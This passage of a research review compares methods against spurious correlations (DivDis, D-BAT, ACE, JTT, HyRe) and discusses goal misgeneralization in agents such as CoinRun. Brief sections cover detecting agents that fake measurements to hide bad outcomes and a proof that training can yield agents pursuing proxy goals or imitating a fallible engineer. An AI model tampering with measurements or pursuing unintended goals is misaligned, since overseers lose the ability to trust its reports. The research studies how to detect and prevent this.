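Lee and colleagues built six tasks from Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in which the label and a spurious attribute are completely correlated in the training data. DivDis used two heads and 16 target labels. Its unlabeled data came from the original validation sets, which still contain the combinations of label and attribute missing from training. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Random guessing would score 50%, or 33% on MultiNLI, which has three labels.

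| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA | open mouth | lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA | attractiveness | smile | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA | wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | heavy makeup | big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI | relation of two sentences | negation words | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

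ERM and group DRO had no access to the target data, so their low scores mainly confirm that the source data alone can't identify the intended rule. The exception is wavy hair, where DivDis scored lower than both. ERM already reached 71.9% on that task, so hair was probably the easier feature to learn, and training the heads to disagree reduced accuracy.

A more informative comparison gave the competing methods target labels too. One method added the labeled target examples to ERM's training data, and the other, DFR, retrained only the last layer. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either method did with 128. Neither had the unlabeled target data that DivDis used, but the result suggests that choosing between two rules that have already been learned takes far fewer labels than learning a new one.

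The first stage accounts for nearly all of the benefit. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, an ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%, and using target labels to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis scored 82.4%. The Waterbirds validation images also suited the penalty because they are balanced between backgrounds, so the bird rule and the background rule are independent and disagree on exactly half of the images.

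### Results on less artificial data

In the Camelyon17 tumor task, nobody has specified which wrong rule a model might learn. DivDis scored 90.4% on the unseen hospital, ahead of NoisyStudent, the next best method in the comparison, at 86.7%. The comparison did not include SwAV, which reached 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' tests of methods that use unlabeled data, so DivDis is competitive on this task but not clearly the best.

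Another test used chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these patients already have a drain in the chest, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Lee and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For patients without a drain, AUC rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis. The gain is small, and Lee and colleagues still needed to know which images showed a drain, because they sampled the unlabeled data to contain equal numbers with and without one.

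DivDis did poorly on CelebA's ordinary blond-hair task, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% whether or not group labels were available for tuning. JTT scored 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them. On ordinary Waterbirds, DivDis scored 85.6% with group labels for tuning and 81.0% without, compared with 86.7% and 62.5% for JTT. So when the correlation is incomplete, DivDis depends less on group labels than JTT does, but it isn't more accurate when they are available.

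Lee and colleagues also argue that developers can tune DivDis using only labeled source data, because source accuracy rose and fell with worst-group accuracy across settings. But they showed this on the ordinary datasets, where the source data still contain counterexamples to the spurious correlation. When the correlation is complete, a model can get perfect source accuracy from the spurious feature alone, so the argument is much weaker in the case they designed DivDis for.

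### Finding the intended rule and recognizing it

The second stage can only choose from the rules that the first stage has found. Lee and colleagues tested this with collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. They measured how accurately the best head predicted each image's label when the four no longer matched. For house numbers, the best accuracy was 66.5% with two heads and 75.1% with four. For photos of vehicles, the hardest of the four, it was 51.5% with two heads and 53.4% with four, while a model trained on them directly reached 68.7%. Having as many heads as features therefore doesn't guarantee that any head learns a difficult feature.

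In practice nobody knows how many plausible rules there are. If the developer wants the vehicle rule and no head has learned it, extra labels will only identify the best of the wrong heads.

Someone must also be able to label the disputed cases. A cow in the desert is easy to label, but an unusual tissue sample may need a specialist, and the examples on which heads disagree most could include some that specialists also find difficult. Lee and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no target labels. A person can look at heat maps of the image regions each head uses and reject the head that uses the background. This works when the intended and spurious features occupy different parts of the image. A heat map would be less useful for separating features such as a cell's shape and color.

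### Which unlabeled data to use

Pagliardini and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the source data while disagreeing with the first on unlabeled data. For two labels, the penalty on each unlabeled example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the two models disagree. The penalty is therefore lowest when the models confidently disagree on every example, whereas DivDis would give its highest penalty to models whose predictions are exact opposites.

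Pagliardini and colleagues also tested D-BAT with unlabeled data from outside the test distribution. On Camelyon17, D-BAT scored 93.1% with unlabeled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from another hospital, compared with 80.3% for ERM. On the joined digits and vehicles, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabeled photos showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

Badly chosen unlabeled data can also create a new shortcut. Suppose all the unlabeled photos come from a different camera. The second model could still classify photos from the old camera by the ground, and reverse that answer for photos from the new one. It would fit the source data and disagree with the first model on every unlabeled photo without learning to recognize a cow. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when it is easier to tell the two datasets apart than to learn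 a different feature.

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (September 2026), Yunis objects that developers may not know the test distribution in advance. To avoid needing target data, Yunis trained a series of small networks on images that each joined a digit and a vehicle. After each round, the method identified the three strongest directions in most of the network's weight matrices and barred later networks from using them. The first networks depended entirely on the digit. In later rounds, swapping cars and trucks changed most of the predictions, so those networks had learned to use the vehicle. But when Yunis applied the method to a larger image network, it gave no clear improvement over ordinary ensembles.

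### When the rules rarely disagree

The main technical objection to DivDis builds on the 10% example above. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) define the mix rate as the share of target data on which the candidate rules disagree. They prove that the correct pair of rules achieves the lowest possible DivDis penalty at only one mix rate, which is 50% when both labels are equally common. For D-BAT, the corresponding rate is 100%.

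Their own method, ACE, requires the developer to supply a lower bound on the mix rate. If the bound is 10%, ACE selects the 10% of target examples on which the heads already seem most likely to disagree, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those examples only. The correct rules then achieve the lowest possible penalty at any mix rate above the bound, provided the bound also holds for each direction of disagreement. This property is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. ERM has it too, because a loss that ignores diversity can't penalize the correct pair.

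Daniels and colleagues tested two versions of ACE, with bounds of 10% and 50%, on six datasets with complete correlation, mostly of images. They varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and measured how well the heads recovered both the intended and the spurious rule. As the theory predicts, DivDis's results peaked at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT's at 100%. The more cautious version of ACE, with the 10% bound, outperformed the other methods at a mix rate of 10% but got worse as the rate rose. The version with the 50% bound was the best method at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that.

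On the ordinary Waterbirds data, ACE with a bound of 50% had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ERM and 33.1% for D-BAT. The DivDis result varied by about 8 points between runs, so ACE's lead over it could be chance. With a bound of 10%, ACE scored only 53.9%, so a poor guess about the mix rate can lower accuracy more than switching from ACE to DivDis does.

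Daniels and colleagues have an interest in the outcome of the comparison, since they describe ACE as patent pending and two of them work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the research. They do acknowledge that their procedure for estimating the mix rate from unlabeled data uses a threshold they chose knowing the true answers, and that heads may still learn to disagree based on irrelevant features.

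*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) also reports this sensitivity to target data, finding that the best diversity penalty depends on how strongly the spurious feature and the label remain linked in the unlabeled data. The results also depended heavily on the network's architecture and pretraining, and the best choice on one dataset was not reliably the best on another. A developer with no target labels would have trouble knowing which combination to use.

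### Diversity in language models

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, and Yunis's attempt to extend diverse training to language models failed. Yunis trained ensembles of six small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on simple children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The baseline, an ensemble whose members differed only by chance, had a loss of 7.68 (lower is better).

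Yunis tried penalizing similarity between the models' internal features, rewarding differences between their predictions, and giving more weight to words that earlier models had predicted wrongly or with uncertainty. The losses ranged from 7.65 to 7.72, differences about as large as the variation between runs. The penalty on internal similarity had raised accuracy on a new image classification task from 29.8% to 35.7%. In the language models, it made the internal features less alike, but the models still behaved similarly.

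These experiments didn't test DivDis because they used neither its mutual-information penalty nor unlabeled target data. The models also predicted the test text very poorly, with a loss of 7.68, equivalent to choosing among roughly 2,200 equally likely tokens at each step. The result is evidence against several generic ways of making small language models more diverse, but it doesn't show whether DivDis would work on a capable model with examples that separate the candidate rules.

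## Goal misgeneralization and how far the results carry over

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent can learn the wrong goal in much the same way that a classifier learns the wrong rule, but where the classifier only gives wrong answers, the agent can take a series of skilled actions toward that goal.

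### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provided the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards, to train agents on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin.

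An agent can also hit the coin by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, which suggests that the agent had collected most of its coins without aiming for them.

It is less clear which goal the agents had learned instead, because "run right" and "reach the end wall" also led to the same behavior in training. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, so it had apparently learned a different shortcut from the part that chooses actions.

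Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of competence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and therefore incurred repeated penalties, scoring far worse than random movement would.

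Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward. The reward in CoinRun was correct, and agents that ran past the coin scored badly on it. If the developers had instead rewarded the agents for reaching the right-hand end, running past the coin would have earned a full score.

The two faults can be hard to tell apart in practice. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned from mostly innocent questions to be informative. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault.

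### From classifiers to agents

The analogy with the classifiers in the previous sections has four steps:

1. The training data fit both the intended goal and a proxy, which is another goal that leads to the same behavior in training.
2. The learner's bias favors the proxy.
3. In use, the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior.
4. The system remains competent, so it pursues the proxy effectively.

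Classifier experiments are good evidence that two rules can fit the same training data, that networks often learn the unintended one, and that the difference shows up later on data where the rules disagree. For instance, when background and bird type were completely correlated in the Waterbirds training data, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 7.0%, far below chance, so the network was consistently classifying by background.

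Predicting which proxy a learner will favor is harder. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to find colored shapes in mazes, but theirs generally chose by shape. The claim that networks prefer simple features is therefore too vague for predicting what an agent will pursue.

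The classifier experiments don't test whether competence survives a distribution shift. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities and goals are difficult to separate in supervised learning, which is how classifiers are trained. Shah and colleagues do count some classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization, such as a skin-cancer detector that responded to rulers in the photos. They consider a model capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well. By that standard, the Waterbirds network also kept its capability, since it recovered when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer. But labeling a photo takes one step and requires no planning or recovery from setbacks, so evidence that a system can keep pursuing a wrong goal has to come from agents.

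Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one object, or first one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent. In 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents had something like a stable ranking of goals, at least in small mazes.

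Preferences an agent learned in its first training stage also persisted after the second, even when the new goal didn't involve them. This persistence could weaken any remedy applied late in training. JTT discards its first model, so a shortcut learned there can't persist in the second. Developers of large AI systems, by contrast, usually train one model through several stages.

### Giving rare cases more weight

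JTT upweights the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. The equivalent for CoinRun is to train on some levels where the coin is away from its usual place. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. But a developer may not know what to vary.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find the informative levels automatically. It relies on regret, the difference between the best return (total reward, with later rewards counting less) that any policy could get on a level and the return the agent actually gets. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, with $V$ as the expected return, the regret is

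$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, the proxy fails on only 1% of training levels, and training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best average. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop while the agent still pursues it.

Minimax regret training instead minimizes regret on the worst level. A perfect agent that can see the whole level has zero regret everywhere. An agent within 0.02 of that ideal on its worst level loses at most 0.02 on every level, and so at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels. Koh and colleagues scored models on their worst domain for the same reason. Minimax regret has the same limit as their approach, since it covers only levels that training can reach.

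Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In one, a mouse must find cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and keys are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test. The researchers varied the share of training levels where the proxy and the true goal differ, from 0.001% to 10%. One group of agents trained on randomly drawn levels. The others trained more often on levels with high estimated regret, which an algorithm stored for reuse.

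When trained on random levels, agents in the corner and key mazes learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels were informative. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%, and some succeeded with less. The best of them, which also edited stored levels to make similar ones, succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero percentage Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested.

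That best result depended on a solver that computed the exact highest possible return for each maze, and such a solver is rarely available for a real task. A more practical approach is to estimate that return as the highest the agent has achieved on the level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than random training in the key maze. Agents there seldom got a high return by chance, so the estimate was often too low and the algorithm chose the wrong levels.

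Regret doesn't penalize a failure that no policy could avoid. If a wall blocks the mouse from the cheese, the mouse's return is low but its regret is zero. The errors that JTT uses have no such safeguard, so JTT can upweight examples that the model gets "wrong" only because their labels are incorrect.

But both methods need correct feedback on the rare cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward favors the true goal on informative levels, and they compare this to Liu and colleagues' assumptions in *Just Train Twice*. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases. When the training distribution contained no informative levels, their method worked only if the edits could create them.

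### Keeping several goals open

When no training level is informative, there is nothing to upweight. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) instead applied ACE, Aligned AI's alternative to DivDis, to an agent in *CoinRun*. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels without reward where the coin was elsewhere. ACE used these observations to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at an image of success under each and picked the one for the coin, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps.

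This agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a script that always moved right. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a solution to the CoinRun challenge and a more than fourfold improvement, but the agent still missed 28% of the coins, and the fourfold figure compares only how far each agent beat the script (16.2 percentage points against 3.6). Armstrong and colleagues didn't report how an agent trained with randomly placed coins would do on the same levels, so it is unclear how many of the missed coins could have been reached. The ordinary agent also had no extra practice on the new levels.

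Another version of the agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, without a human choosing between them. It got the coin in 65.4% of levels. Averaging works in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then run to the end. It would be less useful if one goal ruled out the other.

Daniels and colleagues tested DivDis and ACE on measurement tampering detection, a task closer to supervising AI agents. A language model learns to predict several measurements of whether an agent's actions had a good outcome. The measurements are always accurate in the labeled data, but in the unlabeled data the agent may have faked them to hide a bad outcome. The labels therefore fit both "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good", and the methods must distinguish real successes from fake ones.

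DivDis beat the simpler baselines on both datasets, and ACE beat DivDis, most clearly on a set of generated stories. The best method was a probe for evidence of tampering, with an AUC of 0.961 on the stories and 0.985 on the other dataset, where ACE came within 0.01 of it. The probe could use the separate measurements for each case, which ACE and DivDis did not use. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE might be more useful against an agent skilled enough to leave no traces of failed tampering, but they didn't test this.

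The ranking of ACE and DivDis is what one would expect from the mix rate. About 10% of the untrusted cases were fake successes, far below the 50% that suits DivDis. Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with a bound of 10% and built in the fact that agents never tamper when the outcome is good, so ACE had information that a developer might lack. The language models were small, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

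### Hypothesis reweighting

Finn's group has applied a similar idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and can guide its training. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, with Finn as last author, gave one reward model 100 heads. Their method, HyRe, then uses a few labeled examples from a new user or task to decide how much weight each head gets:

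$$w_k \propto e^{-L_k}.$$

Here $L_k$ is the number of those examples that head $k$ gets wrong, so each mistake multiplies that head's weight by about 0.37. DivDis would keep only the best head.

HyRe has no penalty that makes the heads disagree, so it is not a direct extension of DivDis. It relies instead on adding the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network to each head to keep them different. If all the heads learned the same shortcut anyway, reweighting them would change nothing.

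The gains on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were small. A model with 2 billion parameters scored 88.4% without HyRe. With HyRe, it scored 86.5% after one labeled example per task, 88.5% after five and 89.7% after ten. The best possible weighting of the heads, chosen using the test answers, would have scored 93.1%, so the heads differed in useful ways that HyRe could not fully identify from a few labels.

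Lee and colleagues also tried HyRe on four WILDS datasets (CivilComments, Amazon, FMoW and iWildCam) and found no improvement over weighting every head equally. They suspect that none of the heads had learned the behavior these shifts required. HyRe seems to help when people disagree about what they want and the training data reflect several of their views. In goal misgeneralization, there may be no head that has learned the intended goal.

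### When nobody can judge the disputed cases

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that some kinds of training can't rule out goal misgeneralization. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from examples that an engineer has labeled without mistakes. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would believe. These policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

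Suppose two goals require the same behavior in every training situation but very different behavior elsewhere. An agent that pursues the intended goal in training and the other goal everywhere else would have a perfect training record. If a training method could produce any agent with a perfect record, it could produce this one.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform perfectly in training over the others. Real training has biases, which can favor either the intended goal or the proxy. The theorem also shows only that training can produce the wrong agent, not how likely that is. The agents are idealized and choose the best action for their goal under every shift. The result doesn't cover methods that also examine a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for practical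 research.

They also prove the stronger result that every fully capable agent will learn to imitate an engineer whose training labels contain predictable mistakes. This theorem also requires, among other conditions, that the agent makes a single decision and affects its reward only directly, not by changing its surroundings. These two conditions fit answering a question better than running through a maze.

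DivDis relies on correct labels for the disputed cases, but in the code example the engineer would miss subtle bugs and label some faulty programs correct. The head that imitates the engineer would match every label, so DivDis would select it over the head that detects the bugs. Minimax regret training would fail similarly, because the reward would be wrong on exactly the levels that the training emphasizes.

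### Finn's own statements

Other researchers have drawn most of the links between Finn's work and goal misgeneralization. For example, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites the Just Train Twice paper among methods that amplify evidence against unintended goals and lists diversification and disambiguation as a separate approach. Daniels and colleagues name goal misgeneralization as one of the alignment problems that make underspecification important.

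Finn does not appear to have publicly discussed goal misgeneralization by name. In a 2021 talk she presented pessimism, adaptation and anticipation as ways to handle distribution shift, and in 2022 she spoke about it as a form of underspecification. Her project for AI2050, a fellowship program run by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, is about correcting models' misconceptions. Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI partly funded the work on HyRe.

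The HyRe paper comes closest to discussing goal misgeneralization. Lee and colleagues, including Finn, write that specifying a task is "inherently iterative and fundamentally incomplete" under any finite set of instructions or examples. That would apply to CoinRun, where 100,000 levels were not enough to establish that the goal was to get the coin. But for reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues describe the danger of unintended behavior from optimizing a misspecified objective, and in CoinRun the objective was correct.
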